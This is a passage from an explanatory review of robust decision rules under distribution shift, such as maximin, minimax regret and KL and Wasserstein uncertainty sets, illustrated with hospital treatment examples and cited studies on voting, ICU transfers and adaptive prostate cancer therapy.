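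Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a similar result for statistical evidence, such as trial results with normally distributed errors. In their framework, the decision maker chooses a rule for how to act on each possible result before seeing the data. They show that never adopting the new policy is a maximin rule if, in some setting where current care does as badly as it ever can, the new policy would do no better.

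Suppose standard care is known to yield 0.50 and a drug might be better or worse. A hospital decides to adopt the drug only if its estimated benefit exceeds three standard errors. If the drug actually does harm equal to one standard error, the hospital still has about a three in 100,000 chance of adopting it, which brings the rule's expected outcome very slightly below 0.50. A hospital that never adopts the drug gets 0.50 in every setting. Never adopting the drug is therefore better under maximin, however large the benefit might be in other settings. Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that the statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin on these grounds in 1951, calling it "ultrapessimistic". According to Montiel Olea and colleagues, if both treatments could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is usually maximin optimal, so the criterion gives no guidance.

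The robust methods in the previous section avoid this extreme because they centre the uncertainty set on the records, so a better trial result raises the drug's worst-case value by as much as it raises the estimate. But the comparison is still biased against the drug if the hospital treats only the drug's value as uncertain, as hospital A's review committee did with its new policy. With standard care fixed at 0.50, maximin starts rejecting the drug at a radius of 0.02 instead of 0.056.

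Minimax regret usually makes more use of a trial than maximin does. Manski reports Stoye's 2009 finding that, in trials of moderate size that compare two treatments in equal groups, choosing the treatment with the better average result exactly or nearly minimises the largest regret. Stoye also found that minimax regret makes no use of the trial results if patients differ on a continuous measure, such as blood pressure, and the analyst assumes nothing about how response varies with it. No future patient then matches a trial patient exactly, and results from near matches get no weight. Replacing maximin with minimax regret does not help in this case, because the trial is useless without some assumption linking similar patients.

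### Evidence from several hospitals

A baseline can similarly dominate the answer when researchers estimate a treatment's effect. In *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024) predict effects in a new place from studies at several sites. They assume that, for each kind of patient, the effect in the new place is a weighted average of the effects at the sites, with unknown weights. Their estimate minimises the largest possible squared error.

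For example, suppose three hospitals find average gains of −1, 2 and 8 days at home from a treatment, and the gain is the same for all patients within each hospital. The minimax regret estimate is 3.5 days, midway between the extremes, so it can be wrong by at most 4.5 days. Another method chooses the estimate with the best worst-case improvement in accuracy over a baseline estimate. If the baseline is "no effect", this method yields zero, because zero lies between −1 and 8. If the hospitals had instead found gains of 2, 5 and 8 days, it would yield 2, the possible value nearest to zero, while minimax regret would yield 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method returns the baseline whenever the baseline is in the uncertainty set.

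These methods were compared in simulations with ten sites, 5,000 patients in total and 1,000 repetitions. Minimax regret had the smallest worst-case error. The baseline method, whose estimates are pulled towards zero, had large errors at several sites. A model fitted to all the data at once did badly when the new place differed from the pooled population, and large sites dominated it when sample sizes were unequal. Because minimax regret guards against the extremes, it was less accurate than the alternatives at some sites with middling effects. In the three-hospital example, a single unusual hospital could move the estimate by several days, although analysts can limit this by capping each site's weight. The simulations measured errors in estimated effects, not how many patients would get the wrong treatment under each method.

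### Objections to minimax regret

The economist and statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because an option nobody chooses can change which option the rule selects. The invented figures below are average days at home under three drugs in two possible settings.

| Drug | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
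| A | 17 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 11 | 18 | – | 6 |

If everyone must get the same drug, minimax regret picks A when only A and B are available, but picks B when C is added. Maximin picks B both times. Chernoff thought it unreasonable that C should affect the choice between the other two. Manski cites Amartya Sen's reply that such consistency conditions cannot be judged apart from the context of a decision. Manski himself replies that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that when the minimax regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every setting and better in some. In the table, patients in setting 2 could have had 18 days with C, which makes A's 13 a bigger failure than it seemed. This seems a fair defence, but a policy's regret then depends on which alternatives the analyst thought to include.

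A second difficulty is that many rules can be optimal at once. This happens under *partial identification*, when even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a range of possible effects. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that has no trial of its own and relies on trials in other countries, assuming that effects differ by no more than a fixed amount per unit of difference between countries. If the largest possible difference between the effect at home and the effect in the most similar country is less than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the single optimal rule adopts or rejects the policy outright. If the possible difference is larger, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret, and none of them is a simple cut-off on the estimate.

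These rules can give different advice. In one illustration from Montiel Olea and colleagues, the standard error is 3.9 and the effect can differ between the two countries by up to 18.75. If the estimate from the similar country is 20, one optimal rule gives the new policy to everyone and another gives it to about 92% of people. The second rule comes from work by Stoye and from Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023), which derives an exact minimax regret rule for a broad class of such problems. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest using the optimal rule that least often gives the policy to only some people. A weaker standard would reject a rule only if another rule never does worse and sometimes does better. They prove that every rule meets this standard under partial identification, so it does not narrow the choice.

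Finding an exact minimax rule is also computationally intractable in general. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the best rule when the candidates form a finite list. With 100 candidate rules, losses between 0 and 1, and a margin of 0.05, about 3,700 rounds are enough.

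Minimax regret can also favour a treatment because little is known about it. In Manski's example from Utah, judges sentenced 11% of a group of juvenile offenders to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of the others. If the analyst assumes nothing about how judges chose, the success rate from confining everyone could be between 2.5% and 91.5%, because nobody knows how the other 89% would have responded. The success rate from confining nobody is between 36.5% and 47.5%. The first interval has the higher midpoint, so an analyst using minimax regret would confine everyone, while one using maximin would confine nobody. By the same reasoning, a hospital could adopt a harsh and rarely used treatment, so bounds this wide are a poor basis for minimax regret.

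Minimax regret does not always favour the newer or less familiar option, though. Yata used it to assess whether to extend a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The programme had ranked villages by a score and built schools in the highest-ranking ones, and the extension would cover the top fifth of the villages that had missed out. Yata bounded the effect there by assuming a limit on how fast school enrolment changes with the score. Over a plausible range of limits, the minimax-regret choice was not to build, because the schools would not be worth their cost.

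### Who can reasonably prefer maximin?

A hospital that follows minimax regret accepts a lower worst-case average outcome than one that follows maximin. At a radius of 0.2, the average outcome could fall to 0.28 if everyone gets the drug, compared with 0.37 under standard care. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, considered maximin reasonable for someone who has no probabilities for the possible settings. But minimax regret does not need those probabilities either, so the argument for maximin has to be that it guarantees a better worst case.

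The case for maximin is strong if an average outcome below some level would be ruinous and gains elsewhere could not make up for it, as when a small clinic would have to close. It is also strong if a real opponent picks the setting to do damage. Maximin also suits someone who can rank outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another, because regret is a difference between outcomes and has no meaning without that information.

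These conditions seem unusual for a hospital choosing between two treatments for the same patients. If the hospital thinks bad outcomes deserve extra weight, it can build that weight into the outcome scale and still count the benefits it might miss. Manski notes that maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice if the best attainable outcome is the same in every setting.

### Averaging over settings, or aiming for a target

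A Bayesian hospital assigns a probability to each possible setting and picks the policy with the highest average outcome. If its probabilities are balanced around the records, the drug's expected advantage is 0.10 at any radius, so the hospital gives everyone the drug. Manski finds that minimax regret also agrees with a Bayesian in the voting example, if the Bayesian expects the new policy's welfare to be at the midpoint of its bounds. But a Bayesian has no reason to divide patients unless the options tie, because the expected outcome changes linearly with the share treated.

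The Bayesian approach also lets a hospital use what it knows about itself. Suppose it considers only the two extreme settings at a radius of 0.2, where the drug's effect is either -0.24 or +0.44. It should then reject the drug if it thinks the bad setting is more than 65% likely. Older equipment or sicker patients than in the trial might justify that belief, but a general worry that things could go wrong would not.

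The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. Manski writes that Bayesians have not agreed on a default for people without firm beliefs, and that spreading probabilities over all possible distributions of outcomes is mathematically delicate. A compromise is to specify a range of plausible probabilities and then apply maximin or minimax regret to the resulting averages.

Another advantage of Bayesian rules is that the decision maker has no reason to abandon them after seeing the data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that maximin and minimax regret rules can lack this advantage. It mentions an agency that publishes an approval rule for drugs and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. A worst-case rule typically makes the same choices as a Bayesian with a particular set of probabilities, called the least favourable prior. In the drug example with divided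 treatment, this prior gives the bad setting a probability of 65%, which makes the two treatments look equally good. That figure follows from the sizes of the possible losses and need not match anyone's beliefs, so a doctor who sees the trial results may not find the rule's advice convincing.

Under *robust satisficing*, the hospital sets a target, the lowest average outcome it would accept, instead of a radius. It then picks the treatment that meets this target up to the largest radius. With a target of 0.45, the drug meets it up to a radius of 0.045 and standard care up to 0.031, so the hospital chooses the drug. With a target of 0.40, the drug meets it up to 0.08 and standard care up to 0.125, so the hospital chooses standard care. A target may be easier to discuss with clinicians than a divergence. But robust satisficing uses the same worst-case values as maximin, so it also leaves out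 what patients on standard care would have gained from the drug.

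## Which assumptions about the shift make the worst case too severe?

In the running example, maximin rejects the new drug at a radius of 0.2. The rejection depends partly on the decision rule and partly on which settings the analyst includes in the uncertainty set. Some of these settings could never occur at the hospital, and a policy that guards against them gives up value without gaining any protection.

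Suppose the drug works much better for some kinds of patients than for others. Its SD of 0.5 combines an SD of 0.4 between kinds of patients and an SD of 0.3 among patients of the same kind (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). The hospital now counts its patients and finds the same mix as in the records, so only responses to treatment can differ. At a radius of 0.2, the drug's worst-case value is then 0.60 − 0.3 × √0.4, or 0.41, instead of 0.28. Standard care's is still 0.37, because every kind of patient averages 0.50 under it. Maximin now chooses the drug at any radius up to 0.5, compared with 0.056 before.

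### One radius for two kinds of change

Blanchet and colleagues use a *joint* set, in which a single radius limits changes in patient mix and changes in response together. The KL divergence is the sum of these two parts:

$$D(P\,\|\,P_0)=D(P_X\,\|\,P_{0,X})+\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[D(P_{Y|X}\,\|\,P_{0,Y|X})\big]$$

Here $P_X$ is the mix of patients and $P_{Y|X}$ is the distribution of outcomes among patients with features $X$. The adversary can divide the radius between the two in any proportion. For the drug, it would allocate 64% to patient mix and 36% to responses, because that split lowers the average most. The joint method cannot use the fact that the patient mix is unchanged.

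Mu, Chandak and colleagues, in *Factored DRO* (2022), give each kind of change its own radius. (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimization, the general name for these worst-case methods.) Their algorithm starts with responses. For each kind of patient $x$ and each action $a$, it finds $Q(x,a)$, the lowest average outcome within a response radius $\delta_c$. It then treats these lowered averages as if they were the outcomes and finds the least favourable mix of patients within a patient radius $\delta_x$:

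$$V(\pi)=\min_{P_X:\,D(P_X\|P_{0,X})\le\delta_x}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_X}\big[Q(X,\pi(X))\big]$$

Both steps use the dual. The values $Q(x,a)$ do not depend on the policy, so the algorithm computes them only once. When features are continuous and no two patients match exactly, it estimates these values from predicted averages of the outcome, its square and higher powers. Mu and colleagues prove convergence only when there are finitely many kinds of patients.

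### When the robust policy is just the ordinary one

Hospitals often record an outcome as yes or no, such as whether the patient survived. The joint method then has the opposite fault, because its policy is no more robust than the ordinary one. Let $p$ be a policy's success rate, and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The expectation in the dual is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-Y/\alpha)\big]=1-p\,\big(1-e^{-1/\alpha}\big)$$

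This falls as $p$ rises, for every α. A policy with a higher success rate in the records therefore never has a lower worst-case value, at any radius. The joint method picks the policy with the highest recorded success rate, as an ordinary algorithm does. Mu and colleagues explain that the adversary gives all failures the same extra weight, so the comparison between policies does not change.

Suppose a hospital must use the same drug for everyone. Drug 1 cures 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, and drug 2 cures 75% of both. Four in five recorded patients have mild cases, so drug 1 cures 80% overall and the joint method chooses it. If half the patients at the new hospital have severe cases, drug 1 will cure only 65% of patients there, compared with 75% for drug 2. Factored DRO with a response radius of zero switches to drug 2 once the patient radius exceeds 0.028, which allows the share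 of severe cases to rise from 20% to 30%.

As its radius grows, the joint method still gives drug 1 a lower value. A review committee could reject the drug because of this, even though the calculation doesn't make the choice between drugs any safer.

If the hospital can choose a drug for each kind of patient, factored DRO also chooses the same policy as the ordinary method here, giving drug 1 to mild cases and drug 2 to severe ones. With yes/no outcomes and the same response radius throughout, separating the radii changes the policy only if the rule cannot give each kind of patient the drug that suits them.

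Mu and colleagues tested their method mainly on yes/no outcomes. One simulation had 20,000 training records and four actions. In the groups that made up 80% of the records, the actions succeeded 35%, 20%, 50% and 14% of the time. In the other groups, the rates were 35%, 50%, 20% and 14%. The groups alternated in a pattern that a linear rule fits poorly. A rule that treats everyone alike would choose the third action, which succeeds 44% of the time in training but only 26% if the group shares are reversed. The first action is safer because it succeeds 35% of the time in every group.

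The factored policy increasingly outperformed the ordinary one as the test population moved away from the training population, but it did slightly worse when the two populations were nearly the same. The joint method learned the ordinary policy, even though Mu and colleagues gave it the best radius for each test population and kept the factored method's radius fixed.

Factored DRO also did best on two real datasets. In the first, the algorithms used data on about 44,000 people in one city to learn which of five approaches, including doing nothing, would get people to vote. Mu and colleagues then tested the policies on about 12,000 people in other cities. The second was a set of 2,407 images in which one group made up 30% of the training data and 85% of the test data. The response radius in these comparisons was only 0.001, so they mainly test how the methods handle changes in population.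 In a simulation with continuous outcomes, the joint method did learn a good robust policy. The factored policy did equally well on the test population and better on the training population, so it gave up less performance for the same robustness.

### Counting patients instead of guarding against them

A hospital can observe its patient mix before it treats anyone under a new policy. Hospital B knows that four in five of its patients are severe, so it can reweight hospital A's records and get an estimate of 17.2 days, without any worst-case calculation for the mix. It cannot observe in advance how its patients will respond. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, therefore calculate a worst case for responses alone:

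$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P_X}\Big[\min_{Q:\,D(Q_{Y|X}\|P_{Y|X})\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[Y(\pi(X))\,\big|\,X\big]\Big]$$

The minimum is now inside the average over patients, so the adversary chooses the worst responses for each kind of patient but cannot make any kind more common. The main analysis assumes that the mix of patients has not changed, and an extension covers a change that the hospital has observed. The method is still cautious because it assumes that every kind of patient responds as badly as the radius allows at the same time.

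To estimate this value for a policy, the algorithm splits the records into at least three parts. It uses one part to estimate how clinicians chose treatments and to fit the dual's parameters as smooth functions of patient features, because each kind of patient has its own worst case. It uses another to learn to predict the term inside the dual's expectation from patient features, then applies the doubly robust formula to the remaining part. The parts exchange roles, and the algorithm averages the results.

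Learning is simpler than with a joint set, where each candidate policy has its own penalty α. Here the penalty depends only on the kind of patient and the action, so the algorithm fits it once per action and reuses it for every policy. Wang and colleagues prove that regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general.

They compared their method with the joint method in a simulation modelled on Blanchet and colleagues' first simulation. The table gives each learned policy's worst-case value when only responses can change, averaged over 50 repetitions.

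| Radius | Response-only method, 7,500 records | Joint method, 7,500 records | Response-only method, 19,500 records | Joint method, 19,500 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2272 | 0.0554 | 0.2310 | 0.0664 |
| 0.1 | 0.1579 | 0.0548 | 0.1678 | 0.0616 |
| 0.2 | 0.0781 | 0.0182 | 0.0831 | 0.0219 |

Both columns for a given number of records use the same test, so the differences come from the policies, but the test measures what the response-only method is designed to maximise. Wang and colleagues also drew random changes in response at a radius of 0.1, across 100 test datasets, and recorded the lowest average outcome. With 19,500 records, it was 0.2167 for their response-only policy and 0.2020 for the joint policy. That lead of 0.015 is about a seventh of the lead in worst-case value, and it is probably a better guide to what a hospital would gain from using the response-only policy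 under a change that is not designed to do harm.

The response-only method also did better on data from a French experiment that assigned job seekers to counselling by a public agency or by private ones. The outcome was binary: whether a person found work within six months. With a binary outcome, the joint method should learn roughly the ordinary policy, so the response-only method may have done better here because it added protection rather than because it removed excess caution.

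### Outcomes that nobody has recorded

KL sets leave out outcomes that had no chance of occurring in the old setting. A *Wasserstein* set can include them. It measures how much probability an adversary moves and how far he moves it:

$$W(P,P_0)=\min_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\sigma}\big[(y-z)^2\big]$$

Here σ is a plan for moving each old outcome $y$ to a new outcome $z$, and the distance is the smallest average squared change among all plans that turn $P_0$ into $P$. If a tenth of patients have 14 days at home instead of 20, the distance is 0.1 × 6², or 3.6. The same measure works for patient features, such as age.

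Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, argue that KL sets overfit to the worst recorded cases because these sets don't account for how far apart outcomes are. In an artificial example, possible outcomes ran from 0 to 10, and the loss from each was its square. They made each set's radius equal to the exact distance between the old and new settings. They then changed the largest outcome from 10 to 12, as if it were an outlier, without changing its probability in the old data.

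| Old data | Actual average cost in the new setting | Worst case, KL set | Worst case, Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.58 | 49.84 | 43.36 |
| With outlier | 35.58 | 53.07 | 43.72 |

The outlier raised the KL figure by 3.23 and the Wasserstein figure by 0.36. The smaller Wasserstein increase is an advantage if the outlier is a recording error, but a hospital may want the worst case to reflect the outlier if it is a rare but real side effect.

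The choice of distance can also determine whether a treatment passes. Suppose the adversary can move only outcomes, and the outcome scale has no limits. The adversary then lowers the average most efficiently by lowering every outcome by the same amount, so a Wasserstein radius of ε reduces the average by √ε, whatever the SD. The new drug and standard care lose the same amount, and the drug stays 0.10 ahead at every radius. With a KL set, the drug loses more than standard care because its outcomes vary more. Whether a treatment with variable outcomes is more likely to do badly elsewhere is a medical question that the hospital can't settle from either result.

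Wasserstein sets need more information and computing time. The analyst must know which outcomes are possible and how bad each would be. For patient features, someone must also decide how a ten-year difference in age compares with a difference in blood pressure.

### Using medical knowledge to rule out settings

Limiting the shift only by a single distance allows many implausible changes. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) mentions negative ages and very large changes in outcome among patients with the same features. A Wasserstein set could include negative ages if the analyst did not exclude them, but a KL set centred on real records could not. The paper uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to decide what can change.

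An equation sets each variable in the graph equal to the sum of its direct causes' effects, a constant and random noise. For example, LDL cholesterol might raise the risk of a heart attack by different amounts at different hospitals. The analyst fits the equation separately to data from several hospitals, and the adversary can choose any effect between the smallest and largest estimates. If a statistical test suggests that an equation stays the same across places, the adversary cannot alter it.

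Avery and colleagues also prove that many uncertain equations do not affect which treatment is best. A change that affects only variables before the treatment in the graph may make some kinds of patients more common, but the best treatment for each kind stays the same. That choice depends only on the treatment's own effect and what follows from it. A policy's estimated value also depends on the earlier variables, so an analyst must model more to evaluate a policy than to learn one.

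The causal method's estimates of worst-case value were closer to the true worst case than those of joint or factored DRO, both in simulations and on voting data from cities in Michigan, where the true worst case was the city with the lowest result. The learned policies differed less. On the voting data, the causal method's policy was no better than the others and was slightly worse at some sample sizes. A narrower uncertainty set can therefore remove much of the excess pessimism from the estimate of a policy's value without changing which policy the algorithm learns. The higher estimate could still help the policy get past a review committee.

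The method depends on the graph being right. When Avery and colleagues deliberately misplaced more of its arrows, the method's estimation errors varied more. They also assume that all the uncertain equations can take their worst values at the same time, so the method is still somewhat too cautious.

### A fresh worst case in every state

When treatment involves a series of decisions, the adversary can choose how patients' conditions change after each one. Most robust methods assume *rectangularity*, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state. The most common version also allows a separate choice for each action. The uncertainty set then contains every combination of these choices, including any whose choices contradict each other.

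Suppose a drug must clear an infection, and the patient's kidneys must then recover from the drug. Nobody knows how quickly patients at a new hospital break the drug down. If they break it down quickly, it clears fewer infections but does less harm to the kidneys.

| Speed of breakdown | Infection clears | Kidneys recover afterwards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Slow | 90% | 60% | 54% |
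| Rectangular worst case | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The rectangular worst case combines fast breakdown in the infected state with slow breakdown in the recovery state. This cannot happen, because the same patients pass through both. If 45% of patients are known to recover under standard care, a rectangular method rejects the drug even though 54% would recover with it at either speed, and slightly more at speeds in between. Longer treatments can widen the gap between the rectangular worst case and the worst that could actually happen, because the adversary chooses a speed separately for each added state.

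A similar contradiction can arise within one state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example in which one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the adversary chooses it separately for each action, both actions lead to the bad state in the worst case. If the adversary must choose one $p$ for both actions, a policy that picks between them by a coin toss reaches the good state half the time. The uncertainty set in this second case is *s-rectangular*, which means that the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. Grand-Clément adds that random treatment choices may be hard to explain to practitioners.

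Researchers accept rectangularity mainly because it keeps the computation manageable by letting an algorithm work out the worst case one state at a time and combine the results. With no restrictions on the set, finding the worst-case value of even a single policy is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), and so is approximating it, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026). *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes weaker forms of rectangularity as less conservative but says they make the problem harder to solve.

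One compromise is to build all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors and let the adversary change only those factors. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) goes further and does not require rectangularity at all. It studies policies judged by their long-run average reward, a criterion that does not fit a hospital stay well because the stay ends.

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) applies the shared-factor approach to patients on general wards who might need intensive care, using records of almost 300,000 hospitalisations at 21 hospitals in Northern California. Each state in the model is a level of severity, and the policy decides whether to move a patient to intensive care before an emergency forces the move. Genetics or the course of a disease could affect patients at several levels of severity, so the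 model links the transition probabilities for those levels. Under fairly general assumptions, the best robust policy transfers everyone above a certain severity, without random choices.

The robust policy used a lower threshold than the ordinary one, so it transferred more patients. This is probably because the uncertainty is about how patients fare on the ward, and waiting is less attractive if they might do worse there. A cautious policy chooses the option with the less damaging worst case, which is not necessarily the option with less treatment.

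In simulations of a whole hospital, small changes in the transition probabilities worsened mortality, length of stay and crowding in intensive care. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that letting the probabilities vary independently could be overly conservative, and that linking them gave more useful results. Even in the worst case, transferring the patients with the highest risk scores could reduce deaths without greatly increasing crowding. But the model simplifies how doctors decide on transfers, and the researchers did not test the policy on patients.

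### When the set leaves out the real shift

Every restriction in this section can be wrong. Suppose the hospital assumes that its patient mix matches the records and adopts the drug because its worst-case value is 0.41. If the mix has changed by a divergence of 0.2 in the most harmful direction, the drug will average 0.35, even if patients of each kind respond as before. That is lower than the supposed worst case and well below the 0.50 that patients would still average under standard care.

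Shen and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem in data from a trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke. They created a shift by removing half of the patients who were not fully conscious from the training data. Each patient's score counted complications and other events within two weeks, with death counting three times as much as the others. When treatment was assigned at random, the average score was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. A factored KL set gave a worst-case score of 0.30 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.374 at a radius of 0.1, both below the actual test average. At a radius of 1.0, it gave 0.74, almost twice that average. The main Wasserstein method gave worst-case scores above the test average at all three radii tested, but they ranged from 0.59 to 1.05.

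Only the patient mix had changed, so a hospital could have corrected the estimate by counting its patients at each level of consciousness and reweighting. Reweighting would not have been enough for the sepsis protocol in Zambia, because an uncertainty set that allowed only the patient mix to change would have left out the effect of having almost no ventilators.

Assumptions about patient mix are safer than assumptions about how patients respond to treatment, because a hospital can check its patient mix before treating anyone. To rule out a change in responses, it needs other evidence, such as similar treatment effects at several hospitals studied earlier, including some with equipment and staffing like its own.

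## How large a shift should a policy be built to withstand, and what does that cost?

In the running example, the maximin choice is the new drug at any radius below 0.056 and standard care at any larger one. No number of records from hospital A can show which radius is right, because the radius describes how another hospital differs from hospital A. Choosing a radius requires information from elsewhere or a judgement about how much the hospital is prepared to lose.

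The *price of robustness* is the value a hospital gives up by using a robust policy when the shift it guards against does not occur. For the drug, this loss is zero up to a radius of 0.056, because the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. Above that radius, the robust policy switches to standard care and the loss is 0.10, the difference between the drug's average of 0.60 and standard care's 0.50.

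### Measuring how much existing sites differ

An analyst with records from several places can measure how much those places differ and assume the next place will differ by about as much. Blanchet and colleagues do this with the Michigan voting experiment that Mu and colleagues also used. Before a primary election in August 2006, the experimenters randomly assigned 180,002 voters to receive one of four letters or nothing. The mildest letter reminded people of their civic duty. The strongest listed the voting records of the recipient's household and neighbours, and warned that the neighbours would learn whether the recipient had voted this time. Each letter went to one voter in nine, and the other five in nine got nothing.

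Each voter's score is 1 for voting or 0 for not voting, minus a cost that ranges from 0.30 for sending nothing to 0.38 for the strongest letter. Without these costs, the strongest letter would be the best choice for the population as a whole.

To estimate the radius, Blanchet and colleagues randomly put a fifth of the training cities in one group and the rest in another, then calculated the KL divergence between the groups. This divergence was the sum of the difference in who the voters were and the difference in how similar voters responded. They sorted features such as birth year into broad bands, because a year that occurred only in the smaller group would have made the divergence infinite. Over 100 random splits, about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

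This estimate may be too low for a single new city. A fifth of the cities is about twenty, and pooling them cancels out many of their peculiarities, so one city will tend to differ from the rest more than the pooled twenty do. Broader bands also lower the estimate. In another respect the estimate is probably too high, because it counts every difference between cities, including differences in age or household size that may hardly affect turnout, while the adversary can use the whole radius to change turnout. If 30% of people vote without a letter, a radius of 0.2 allows for a city where only 5% do.

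Blanchet and colleagues then trained small decision trees on 100 of the 101 cities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each city. The ordinary policy averaged 0.0386. The robust policies had similar averages, and the one with a radius of 0.1 did slightly better. The table shows how the scores varied between cities.

| Policy | SD across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
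|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0686 | −0.0358 |
| Robust, δ = 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0489 | −0.0223 |
| Robust, δ = 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0518 | −0.0217 |
| Robust, δ = 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0407 | −0.0190 |
| Robust, δ = 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0429 | −0.0202 |

The robust policies did better in the worst cities with apparently no average loss, but the experiment's design kept any such loss small. Blanchet and colleagues set each action's cost close to the share of people who voted under it, so every action scores about zero on average, and replacing one with another barely lowers a policy's average score.

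Some of the improvement in the worst cities may also come from how the test estimates a policy's value. Importance weighting gives a voter who got a particular letter a weight of 9, but a voter who got nothing a weight of only 1.8. In a city with 500 voters, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.065 if the policy sends everyone the strongest letter, and about 0.027 if it sends nothing. A policy that sends fewer letters will therefore have fewer very low scores even if voters respond the same way everywhere.

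With a radius of 0.4, an example tree sent nothing to almost everyone. Blanchet and colleagues explain that this action has the least variable reward. The costs show what this means in practice. At that radius, the uncertainty set includes a city where nobody votes without a letter and fewer than 2% vote after the strongest one. In such a city, only the costs matter, and sending nothing costs least. (With yes/no outcomes and no costs, the joint method would have kept the ordinary policy, but here the costs differ between actions.)

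### Starting from an acceptable loss

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating robustness as insurance. The hospital sets a premium, which is the largest gap it will accept between the ordinary policy's value and the best worst-case value. The analyst calculates the best worst-case value at every radius and chooses the largest radius that keeps the gap within the premium.

In the drug example, the best value with no shift is 0.60. If the hospital accepts a fall of 0.10 in the best worst-case value, it can use a radius of 0.02, where the drug's worst-case value is 0.50. The robust policy at that radius still gives everyone the drug, so the hospital loses nothing if nothing shifts. Blanchet and colleagues call this fall the "price of robustness" and note that the real loss in an unchanged setting is always smaller. Part of the fall, and in this example all of it, is only a lower estimate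 of the policy's value.

A hospital could apply its limit to the real loss instead. A limit of 0.09 would then allow a radius of 0.056, and a limit of 0.10 would allow any radius. Choosing the largest radius would mean giving up the drug and using the entire allowance, which seems a poor reason to withhold a treatment.

Neither version uses any information about the new hospital. A hospital that can accept a large loss would guard against a large shift, even if its patients and equipment were almost identical to hospital A's. Decision makers can still use the calculation to see how much they would lose by guarding against shifts at each radius, which is useful if they already have some idea of how large the shift might be.

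### Sampling the new site

*Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)* (Li, Li and Luedtke, 2020) describes a proposal by Mo, Qi and Liu to use a small *calibration sample* of patients at the new site to set the size of the uncertainty set, which contains possible patient mixes. A constant $c$ determines this size. When $c$ is 1, the set contains only the original mix, and it grows as $c$ increases.

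Li and colleagues ask why the set should be centred on the old site once the hospital has a sample from the new one. They suspect that centring it on the new site would be less conservative when the shift is large. An invented hospital C shows how this can happen. One in ten of its patients are severe, compared with two in five at hospital A, so the rule that gives severe patients the drug yields 21.4 days at home there. A set centred on hospital A needs a radius of 0.23 to include hospital C. But the radius limits the size of the shift, not its direction, so the set also includes hospitals where 73% of patients are severe, and the rule's worst-case value falls to 17.6 days.

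A set centred on hospital C only has to allow for sampling error. Leung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data*, mention a known result that can give its radius. With $n$ patients, $2n$ times the divergence between the sample and the population approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For 50 patients of two kinds, a set with a radius of about 0.038 contains the true mix 95% of the time. If 5 of the 50 are severe, the set includes hospitals with up to about 19% severe patients, and the worst-case value is 20.8 days.

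The same formula would give a misleading radius if the hospital applied it to hospital A's records. With 3,000 patients, the radius would be below 0.001, which allows for chance variation in the records but for almost no difference between hospitals.

Li and colleagues also found that Mo, Qi and Liu's estimates of policy value could be made much more precise. Their own estimators used the calibration sample more fully and did far better in simulations at a range of sample sizes, whether or not the patient mix had changed. But a sample of patient features can't be used to detect changes in how patients respond to treatment, and estimating a treatment effect reliably usually takes many more patients than counting severe cases does.

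### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

The drug abiraterone slows advanced prostate cancer by blocking the production of testosterone, which most of the tumour's cells need. Some cells do not need it, and continuous treatment lets them take over by removing their competitors. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug before that happens, so that enough sensitive cells survive to hold back the resistant ones.

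In a pilot trial with 17 patients, doctors paused abiraterone when a patient's PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half of its starting level. They resumed the drug when PSA returned to its starting level. The median time to progression was more than twice that of a separate group on continuous treatment, and the trial patients were off the drug 46% of the time.

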